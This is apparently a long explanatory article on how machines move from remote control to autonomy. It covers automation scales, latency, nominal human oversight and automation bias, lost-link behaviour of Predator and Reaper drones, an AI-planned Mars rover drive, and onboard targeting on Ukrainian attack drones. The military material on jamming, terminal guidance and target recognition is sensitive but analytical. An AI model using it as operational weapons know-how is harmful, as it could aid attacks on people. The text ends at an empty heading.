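# From remote control to autonomy: how the shift happens in steps and how to detect it

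## Remote control, supervision and autonomy: what the terms mean

In teleoperation, a person continuously steers a distant machine through a communications link. Engineers built crude versions for earth-moving and construction before 1945. At about that time, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed the first modern "master–slave" arms, in which a mechanical hand copies the movements of a distant operator's hand. People later replaced the mechanical linkage with radio or cable to fly aircraft, drive vehicles and work tools on the seabed remotely. Many of these machines now do part or all of the operator's old job themselves. Engineers usually automate one function at a time, and a person usually remains formally in charge throughout, so an outsider has trouble telling how much that person still does.

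In supervised autonomy, the machine performs the task itself while a person watches, approves or can step in. In full autonomy, the machine completes the task, including its critical decisions, with no human input after someone has started it. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, treats teleoperation and full autonomy as opposite extremes and argues that real deployments fall between them, because people supervise dangerous work more closely than safe work. That is plausible for surgery, one of Li's examples, but less obvious for tasks in which the danger comes from speed, where close supervision may be the first thing people give up.

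*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely operated ground robots, describes four modes on a continuum from direct teleoperation through safeguarded teleoperation and shared control to supervised autonomy. In safeguarded teleoperation, a person still drives, but the robot's software checks each command against its own assessment of the terrain and blocks hazardous ones. Whether the driver can override a block depends on the design. So even a robot that would usually be called remote-controlled may have software that can block its driver's commands.

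### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, they reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels. The table paraphrases these levels and adds a last column showing what happens if the person does nothing, which matters for everything that follows.

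| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
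| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, but automating an earlier function limits what a person can do in a later one. An armed drone might fly its own route and merely report its position (level 7), present its crew with a shortlist of possible targets (level 3), and leave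 the weapon release entirely to a person (level 1). Its owner can truthfully say that a person fires every shot, but that person fires at something from the shortlist. If the software left the right vehicle off the list or put the wrong one on it, manual control of the trigger does little to correct the mistake.

The important break in the scale lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine waits for a person's consent before acting. At level 6 the person has only a veto, and the machine acts after a set time unless someone stops it. The two arrangements can look identical on a control-room screen, down to the buttons, but they behave differently when the operator's attention lapses. If the operator turns away for a minute, a consent system is held up for that minute, while a system with a ten-second veto window and a steady stream of proposals can carry out six actions. A broken link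 makes the difference sharper still, because the machine cannot tell whether a veto was never sent or failed to arrive.

From level 7 upward, the person takes no part in the decision, even when sitting at the console. A report after the event lets someone correct the next action, which is useful when a crane has put a container in the wrong stack but doesn't help a person already hit by a shell. For an irreversible act, the four highest levels differ only in who learns about it and when.

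### Lost links, latency and convenience

Three pressures push machines up this scale. The most obvious is that a machine can lose contact with its operator. Engineers program what it does then, called its lost-link mode, and have four basic choices: the machine can stop, return to a known place, continue on its last instructions, or finish the task.

Stopping when the link is lost suits a truck in a quarry but not an aircraft in flight. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same distinction for industrial plants. She wrote that a plant should shut down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap, but that a process such as an aircraft in flight needs stabilising, and designers must decide in advance whether a person or a computer will do it. A machine that returns home or continues along its route needs onboard navigation, but it may not have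 to make the critical decisions itself, provided that its weapon or tool stays idle. A machine that finishes the task is fully autonomous until the link returns. Once engineers have built and tested the software for this, only a policy or a setting prevents the owner from using it when the link is working.

Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and the arrival of the human response to it. It is a problem even when the link holds. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres every second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds means it moves about 4.2 metres, roughly its own length. If the remote driver also needs a second to react, the car travels 18 metres before it starts to brake.

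William Ferrell, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied in the 1960s how people cope with such delays. His apparatus was a deliberately simple mechanical hand that could move in two directions and grip. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators, without instruction, fell into a strategy of "move and wait": they made a short movement blind, stopped until the delayed picture caught up, and then moved again. The habit was regular enough for Ferrell to predict completion times from trials without any delay. To a first approximation,

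time with delay = time without delay + (number of waits × delay).

A ten-second job that needs five waits would thus take about 27.5 seconds at a delay of 3.5 seconds.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, used the same delay to test whether Ferrell's result held for a more capable machine. Black ran videotape from one recorder to a second one 26 inches away, so that the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. Three people used a six-jointed arm to stack blocks, move a peg between holes and fit a plate over a peg. They completed all the tasks by alternately moving and waiting, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay slowed the final positioning most, where the work was finest. The study had only three subjects, but its results agree closely with Ferrell's.

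Moving and pausing works only when the surroundings hold still, as blocks on a table do. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, compAred self-paced work with work at an imposed pace. People who set their own pace began to move and pause once the delay passed 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but took longer. When the experimenters set the pace, errors kept growing as the delay increased, and some participants could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. Traffic and incoming missiles also impose a pace. A designer who cannot shorten the delay can slow the machine down or have onboard systems handle the fast part of the job, but only the second option keeps the machine useful when it has to compete on speed.

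Latency also leaves a controller less time to veto an action. Black put the round trip between the Earth and the Moon by relay satellite at five to six seconds. A controller on Earth with a ten-second veto window would have four or five seconds to read the proposal, judge it and press the button.

Convenience, finally, operates where the link is sound and there is plenty of time. People hand over a function because doing so saves work, and the saving is easy to calculate. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, gave a formula for the number of machines one person can run:

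machines per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore its performance. If a truck runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can attend to five others while it runs, for a total of six trucks. If better software raises neglect time to sixty minutes and cuts interaction time to one, the same person can run 61 trucks.

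The inverse of the formula gives each machine's share of the operator's attention, which is a sixth in the first case and about one minute per hour in the second. In both cases, the calculated number of machines is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the trucks need help one at a time and that the operator understands each situation at once. If every switch takes an extra minute of reading the screens, the first operator can manage four trucks instead of six. A longer neglect time will still appeal to an employer who wants to lower the wage bill, but the formula doesn't measure whether the operator's two minutes improved the outcome.

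### The Mars rovers

Mars rovers are a clear example of latency. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rovers, gives the average distance to Mars as 225 million kilometres. A radio signal takes twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the distance in December 2025 at 362 million kilometres and the one-way signal time at about twenty minutes. At that distance, sending a picture of an obstacle to Earth and getting a reply would take about forty minutes. Perseverance averages about 92 metres an hour when it steers itself, so it would travel some 60 metres in that time.

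Human planners therefore send a Mars rover its route in advance rather than steering it with a joystick. For 28 years they have plotted routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and checked the result after the drive. This is move and wait with very long moves. Between waypoints, Perseverance's onboard navigation software scans up to 15 metres ahead and plans a path around hazards. People mark areas where the rover must stay or must not go, but once it sets off "it's on its own", according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

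The usual figure for the share of Perseverance's driving that is autonomous is more than 90 percent. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) repeated it in October 2026, when the rover passed 45.22 kilometres, and gave about 5 percent for the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) counts three kinds of driving as autonomous. As of September 2024, the rover had covered 75.1 percent of its distance finding its own way around hazards and 0.6 percent in a mode in which it stops at a hazard. Over another 15.3 percent, its computer mapped the terrain ahead, but the wheels followed the path from Earth regardless of the map. Together these make 91 percent. The hazard-avoiding share is the better measure of how much of the distance the rover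 drove on a path it chose itself, and *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 75.3 percent up to December 2025.

The rover needs onboard navigation because of the delay, but convenience also plays a part. Verma and colleagues write that the team often chooses it because it is about as fast as following a path planned by humans. The team can also go back to planning the route itself. In March 2024 the rover entered terrain too broken for its software to find a safe route, and for two months it drove only as far as human planners could see. Those 35 drives averaged 43 metres a day, compared with 130 metres for drives using onboard navigation.

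On 8 and 10 December 2025 the laboratory automated the planning as well. Engineers gave orbital images and slope data to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which produced the waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which is true only of the draft. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic says the drivers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. They divided the route more finely at a narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples beside it more clearly. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale, at which people approve the machine's suggestion, although here they also edited it.

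### Nominal control

Nobody sent the unedited plan, so it is unknown whether those edits changed where the rover ended up. They may have, since Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Control is nominal when a person is formally in charge but outcomes would be almost the same without them. The test is how much outcomes would differ if the same machine met the same situations with and without the person. The person's job title and the buttons they can press are irrelevant. Arms-control negotiators argue over a related legal standard, meaningful human control, which would require people to have real influence over the use of force.

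Measuring a reviewer's control over a machine requires independent knowledge of when the machine was wrong, as well as a count of rejections. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 machine recommendations and rejects ten, changing at most 1 percent of outcomes. If the machine made ten mistakes and the reviewer rejected exactly those, the reviewer rarely intervened but had full control where it was needed. If the machine made 100 mistakes and the reviewer rejected ten recommendations at random, the reviewer would catch about one mistake and let 99 through. The override rate is 1 percent in both cases.

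It also matters which person one imagines removing. If an official signs the rover's plan each morning without reading it, removing that official changes nothing. But without the planners who mark the forbidden zones, the rover may be lost within a week. People can have a strong influence by setting limits and goals early in the process, even if the machine steers for three quarters of the distance. Conversely, human control may be only nominal even when a person must sign off on every action. The share of work that a machine does alone is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone controls it.

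Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is one reason signatures become a weaker check. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Both errors are hard to spot from outside because a reviewer who agrees out of habit leaves the same record as one who agrees after careful thought.

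Bainbridge identified a deeper problem that would remain even if operators were unbiased. She wrote mainly about the process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they did not know how to automate. The main ones are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation weakens the operator's ability to do either.

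Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again, and they have to take over just when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran processes by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which a supervisor who must act within seconds cannot do. The first generation of supervisors had learned the job by hand, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills.

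People have trouble monitoring automation. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm system has failed. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond recovery.

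The half-hour limit applies to quiet work. Another of Bainbridge's arguments is more relevant to a busy reviewer who approves a recommendation every minute. Engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, more quickly and by more exact criteria. A human monitor therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is applying its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If engineers automated the task because human judgement was not good enough for it, the monitor has no clear basis for rejecting a result, and Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

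Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies and on observation of plants, and it gives no rate at which supervisors fail. She proposes hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, automatic systems whose failures are obvious, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Later, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported an experiment on intermediate levels of automation as a way of keeping operators involved. All of these measures cost money or slow the work. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them. These systems also have the longest neglect times, and their owners have the most to gain by employing fewer people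 and giving each of them more machines.

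## Predator and Reaper drones: what an aircraft does when its link fails

A drone cruising well above the terrain has a long neglect time, because its autopilot can hold height and heading for hours. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are armed propeller aircraft that the American company General Atomics built for the US Air Force. Their crews sit in ground control stations, often on another continent, and the Air Force calls the aircraft "remotely piloted". When the link to the crew fails, the aircraft is meant to enter lost-link mode, in which software flies it without human control. Air Force and civilian investigators have described in detail several flights on which that software took over or failed to take over when it should have.

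### Two crews for one flight

For most of these aircraft's history, two crews shared each mission. A launch and recovery crew near the runway handled takeoff over a direct radio link, then handed the aircraft to a distant mission crew, who flew it over a satellite link. In September 2023, a local crew in Africa launched a Reaper and a crew in Ohio flew its mission in the Middle East, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. In each ground station, a pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, while a second crew member operates the cameras and weapons.

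Latency is the main reason for the split. Sending a picture to the pilot and a command back through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second, not counting processing. That delay hardly matters in cruise, but it is a long time for a pilot correcting for a gust just above the runway. Local crews found landing difficult too. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded an Air Force wing at Kandahar, Afghanistan, said that pilots worked with a keyboard and a view like "looking through a soda straw". He compared flying a Predator that had burned most of its fuel to flying a paper airplane.

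### The lost-link routine

A Predator has two links to its crew. The command link carries the pilot's inputs to the aircraft, and the return link brings back instrument readings and video. If only the return link fails, the aircraft still responds to the controls, but the pilot can't see what it is doing. The crew's lost-link checklist therefore begins with switching off the command link. This forces the aircraft onto its emergency mission, a route the pilot entered in advance and should update during the flight.

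Most outages last only a few seconds. According to *War zones*, a 2014 Washington Post investigation based on more than 50,000 pages of accident records, the aircraft circles until the link returns and, in the worst case, should fly back to its launch base by itself. A timer can limit how long it waits. FlightGlobal's Graham Warwick described the settings for the Predator B, a civil version of the Reaper that the US border agency flew along the Mexican border in 2006. If it lost its link, it was to follow emergency waypoints to a safe area and circle there. If it had no contact after 30 minutes, it was to come down at a place chosen beforehand.

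Meanwhile the crew tries to reconnect by switching consoles, calling maintenance staff and checking with the satellite station. One Predator pilot told investigators that after three to five minutes a crew starts to suspect that the aircraft is lost. If it gets close enough to base, a ground station may reach it by direct radio. If both direct radio and the automatic return fail, a Predator B flies on until it runs out of fuel and crashes somewhere along its route, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007). Some aircraft were programmed to end the flight sooner. In February 2009 an electrical fault cut all communications with a Predator near Balad in Iraq, and the aircraft shut down its own engine, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009).

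The lost-link routine depends on what the pilot last stored. In May 2017 a local crew in the Middle East was about to land a Reaper when a second Reaper on the ground drowned out its signal. The pilot had tried to send a new emergency route, but it never arrived. When the crew cut the command link, as the procedure required, the aircraft followed the old route, which still included all its mission waypoints. It did not have enough fuel to visit them all and return, and it crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes later, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018). The software kept to the stored route as programmed, whereas a person would probably have turned the aircraft round.

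The routine also depends on the flight computer, so it protects much less well against a fault in that computer than against a radio failure. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on a Predator lost in January 2016 found that a computer fault had broken the link and probably corrupted the emergency mission too. The aircraft descended towards an unplanned waypoint until it hit the ground. In August 2017 the same component failed on another Predator, and U.S. Air Force investigators found no evidence that the aircraft had attempted its emergency mission.

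None of the routines described in these investigations includes an attack. The stored mission sets the aircraft's route, and only the crew can fire. The Predator's Hellfire missiles also need a laser spot on the target, which the crew provides. An aircraft without a link may therefore carry live missiles to the wrong place, but it doesn't choose a target or release a weapon. It can still endanger people on the ground by crashing, and in the Balad case the software initiated the crash.

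### When the link comes back

An aircraft that loses its link near the ground needs a different safe response, because it can't circle on a runway. One Reaper was rolling out after landing when another unit's signal interfered with its own. Air Combat Command reported that the aircraft's built-in procedure called for full power and another take-off, and that it ran off the runway. In August 2023 a Reaper lost its command link at touchdown at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada and climbed away automatically. The link returned within seconds, but the aircraft stalled four seconds later and hit the runway. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed the loss of the link and the crew, who had not followed the go-around procedure or checked their throttle and pitch settings.

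The crew of a Predator lost in March 2016 made a similar mistake over a longer period. Their console froze and both links failed, so they moved control to the second crew member's console. For a few seconds they saw the aircraft flying its emergency mission, and then the return link failed again. They assumed the aircraft was still heading home. In fact the command link was working, so they were controlling the aircraft without knowing it, and it had turned back to its earlier heading. The throttle lever on the second console, which normally controls the camera's zoom, was at idle, so the aircraft had to descend to hold its set airspeed. According to the U.S. Air Force report, it probably hit the ground about 15 minutes after they switched consoles.

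Ten years earlier, switching control from one console to another had also brought down a border agency Predator B near Nogales, Arizona. A lever on the second console was in the position that cut off fuel. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the pilot saw the aircraft losing height without knowing why, and deliberately turned off the ground transmitter so that the lost-link routine would take over. The routine called for a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without engine power. Air traffic controllers expected the aircraft to fly home as it had before. According to the NTSB, the border agency had changed the stored route without telling the controllers, who did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours. Even outsiders who know that an aircraft has a lost-link mode can't predict its movements without the current route.

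### The Reaper shot down in September 2009

On 13 September 2009 a crew in the United States lost control of an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's official statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, says the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed Air Force aircraft brought it down in a remote area. *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, gives a fuller account from leaked military documents. The pilot tried repeatedly to regain control as the Reaper approached Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter then fired a missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The satellite link came back at that point, and the controllers steered the Reaper into a mountainside.

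A working lost-link routine should have made the aircraft circle or turn back. The routine may not have started, as in August 2017, or it may have followed a bad route. The Air Force said a board would investigate, but no finding appears to be public. Drone Wars UK, which keeps a list of drone crashes, cites Air Force investigations for many of its entries but only a press report for this one. The case shows that the routine could fail on an armed aircraft and that the last safeguard was a crewed aircraft. It does not show how often the routine failed.

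### Landing by hand and landing automatically

In 2009 Air Force pilots still landed their Predators by hand. The US Army typically used automatic landing for its Warrior, a close relative of the Predator that it later renamed the Gray Eagle. Malenic reported in *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* that in April John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for not following instructions to fit automatic landing to every Predator.

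Young's spokesman said that the Air Force had bought 195 Predators and lost 65 in Class A accidents, the most serious category. According to *No Robot in the Loop Here* (2009), the spokesman attributed 36 percent of the accidents to human error, often connected with problems in the ground station, and about 15 percent of the losses, or roughly ten aircraft, happened during landing. Even a perfect automatic landing system would have prevented only about one loss in seven. Young expected a 25 percent reduction from automatic landing and better ground stations together. The Class A figures don't support a General Atomics executive's claim to The Washington Post that pilots' landing mistakes had caused most Predator accidents, though the claim may be true of minor accidents.

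The evidence that the Army did better was weak from the start. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon spokesman had no Army data for comparison. Later figures from The Washington Post and from C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) look much worse for the Army, but they measure different things.

| Aircraft | Landing | Period | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Accidents counted |
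|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, Air Force | By hand | First dozen years | 13.7 | Class A |
| Predator, Air Force | By hand | 2009 to about 2014 | 4.79 | Class A |
| Reaper, Air Force | By hand | Five years to about 2014 | 3.17 | Class A |
| F-16 fighter, Air Force | Pilot on board | Five years to about 2014 | 1.96 | Class A |
| Gray Eagle, Army | Automatic | 2016 | 19.6 | Several classes |
| Gray Eagle, Army | Automatic | 2017 | 15.5 | Several classes |

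The Gray Eagle rates follow from C4ISRNET's figures of one accident every 5,108 hours in 2016 and 12 accidents in 77,389 hours in 2017. C4ISRNET's yearly totals for 2013 to 2017 add up to 47 accidents, but it counts only 35 as Class A, so the totals must include less serious accidents. If two thirds of the accidents in 2016 and 2017 were Class A, the Gray Eagle's Class A rate for those years would be about 12 per 100,000 hours, still well above the Reaper's.

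Automatic landing didn't necessarily make the Gray Eagle more dangerous. At least 11 of its 35 Class A accidents apparently came from engine problems, and seven involved lost links. Two aircraft ran out of fuel in a holding pattern. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) argues that accident rates should be compared at similar totals of flight hours, because a type that has flown 140,000 hours is at an earlier stage than one with more than four million. The two services also trained their operators differently, and Army safety officials said in 2013 that commanders were failing to report many drone accidents. The Predator's accident rate fell by almost two thirds while pilots were still landing it by hand, so experience and other improvements probably mattered more than the method of landing.

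The Air Force adopted automatic landing anyway. In *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (ASDNews, 2018), General Atomics announced the first automatic Reaper landing and promised greater safety, operation in stronger crosswinds and less work to deploy the aircraft. An operational test followed in February 2021. In *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*, Rio Rosado (2021) describes the pilot's part as activating and monitoring a pre-planned procedure.

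Five months later, a crew at Nellis Air Force Base used a satellite link to taxi a Reaper and take off from Creech, 55.6 miles away. Air Combat Command noted that every landing had previously needed a specialised crew on site. Because onboard software made the fast corrections, the satellite delay no longer ruled out a distant landing. Munguia, in *SLR*, gives another military reason, which is that the Air Force can keep more people and equipment away from places under threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite in* quotes a spokesperson saying that a human crew must still ensure the safety of the flight.

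### One crew, several aircraft

Once an aircraft can fly itself in cruise, commanders may be tempted to give its crew another one. The Air Force was already doing something similar in July 2008, when crew members in one ground station were flying three Predators over Afghanistan at the same time. The station lost power and every screen went black. When the power returned several minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed, but the third had disappeared. The formula for machines per operator doesn't account for a fault like this, which affects every aircraft at once.

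Emergencies still require a pilot's judgement, even with more automation. According to the U.S. Air Force report, when a Reaper's engine failed in August 2025, its crew tried to restart it, chose an isolated patch of apparently flat ground and made a forced landing. One person overseeing three aircraft would have had to leave the other two unattended meanwhile.

Software flies the Air Force's newer uncrewed combat aircraft from the outset. Two prototype jets first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The Air Force plans for them to accompany crewed fighters, whose pilots would give them tasks instead of steering them. If the link fails, software keeps flying the aircraft, but the person who has to authorise an attack is cut off. The most important lost-link setting is therefore the one that determines what happens to an attack that has already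 begun.

On the Reaper, the authority to fire has stayed in the ground station while software has taken over flying, first during lost links and later for take-off and landing as well. Neither "remotely piloted" nor "autonomous" describes the whole aircraft, so anyone assessing who controls it has to check flying and firing separately, both when the link is working and when it is down.

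## Small attack drones in Ukraine: from human pilot to onboard targeting

A small attack drone strikes by carrying its explosive into the target, so flying and firing cannot be separated as they are on the Reaper, where software flies the aircraft and a crew fires its weapons. Software that takes over the end of the drone's flight also takes over part of the attack.

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which usually has four rotors and propellers 7 to 10 inches across. Its pilot steers it by live video from an onboard camera, decides what to attack and can turn away until the moment of impact. Most attacks fail. Front-line operators put the success rate of small, cheap FPV drones at 10 to 15 percent, and at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. These estimates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*,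 a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

### Jamming near the target

These drones are hard to fly even without interference. The pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, with a signal delay of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, and the pilot can't stop and wait for the picture to catch up the way Ferrell's subjects did.

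Jamming can cut the link altogether. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by transmitting strong radio noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 250 metres in nine seconds, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs to steer.

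Some drones have a mode that holds height, speed and direction when the signal fades, so that they can cross a jammed zone and the pilot can regain control on the far side. This resembles a large drone's lost-link routine, except that the drone keeps going instead of circling or turning back. The mode is little use when the target is in the middle of the jammed zone.

Fibre-optic control solves that problem and keeps the pilot in control. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries the video and commands instead of radio, so they can't be jammed. The pilot selects the target and can abort until impact, unless the fibre breaks. The spool adds weight and limits the range, and each drone still needs a trained pilot for the whole flight. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes Russia's fibre-optic and autonomous drones as parts of the same effort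 to get round Ukrainian jamming. Jamming alone therefore doesn't force an army to let software choose targets, but doing so also removes the cable's weight and range limits and reduces the number of pilots needed.

### Locking on to a target the pilot has marked

With terminal guidance, a drone still has a radio link but doesn't need it for the last part of the flight. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its version to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. From then on, one algorithm tracked the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone. The simplest image locks find the marked patch of the picture in each new frame and steer towards it without identifying what it shows. The company's module, a camera and a small computer board, costs about $50 to $100.

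The pilot still selects the target, but may lose the chance to change that decision soon afterward. CSIS says the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, dives on the target without further input once the pilot has locked it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. CSIS also says operators can override autonomous functions, but they can do this only while they have a link.

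Suppose a pilot locks on to a vehicle from one kilometre away, a jammer beside it reaches 300 metres, and the drone flies at 100 km/h. The pilot can intervene for about 25 seconds, until jamming cuts the link for the last 11. If an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle in those 11 seconds, nobody can call off the attack. If jamming covers the whole approach, the pilot cannot intervene after lock-on. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise and lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range makes the attack more likely to succeed, but it also leaves more time for the scene to change between the pilot's decision and the explosion.

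Outsiders have trouble telling from video whether a drone used terminal guidance. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" at the end of an attack. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet strike on a naval drone thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Both accounts may be right, since an operator can leave the feature off.

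### The hit rates reported in March 2025

According to CSIS, software that flies the final approach raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. Soldiers could learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying had required many hours of practice.

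CSIS says several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these hit rates, which were not measured in a trial. Some of those companies sell such systems. CSIS summarises the improvement as "three to four times", but its ranges allow anything from three and a half to eight. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, claimed a two- to threefold gain in efficiency for his own product, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. A hit means an impact within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

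Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. The early hit rates may therefore reflect unusually good crews or easy targets. A large improvement is still plausible because terminal guidance removes two common causes of failure, jamming and delay, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The hit rates also measure only how well software steers towards a target that a person has chosen, so they provide no evidence of how well it would choose targets itself.

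In March 2025, CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield and gave immature technology as the main reason. In December 2024, Ukraine had attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but even that operation relied on remote operators. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, reached a similar conclusion in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025).

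### Software that proposes targets

Target recognition software does more than follow a marked patch. Developers train it on many pictures until it can pick out categories of object in new ones. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit the size of a bar of soap, can detect infantry, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and tanks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers and civilians both drive cars and minivans, so correctly identifying one does not establish whether it is a lawful target.

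The drone works at level 3 on the ten-level scale when the pilot picks from several highlighted objects, and at level 4 when the software highlights only one. The pilot must still approve the target, but this may be a weak check on the software. Analogue video is still common despite its poor resolution, and CSIS notes that decoys and camouflage confuse both algorithms and human operators. A pilot with a blurred picture and a few seconds to decide has little basis for rejecting a highlighted vehicle.

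A drone may need only a change of setting to go from proposing a target to selecting one. Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Bumblebee drone, which soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 they were using. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026), the drone's software recognises a target from a database, locks on and steers the drone to it. The drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. An intact antenna on a recovered Bumblebee would therefore not show that a person had chosen the target.

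Press and military descriptions are often vague about how much a drone does without its pilot. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports that "AI-enhanced" Ukrainian drones attacked trucks, fuel tankers and railway wagons as far as 150 miles behind the front. "AI-enhanced" could mean anything from an image lock to independent target selection. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its forces often called a drone autonomous if it had basic navigation or targeting functions.

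### Drones that choose a target inside a programmed area

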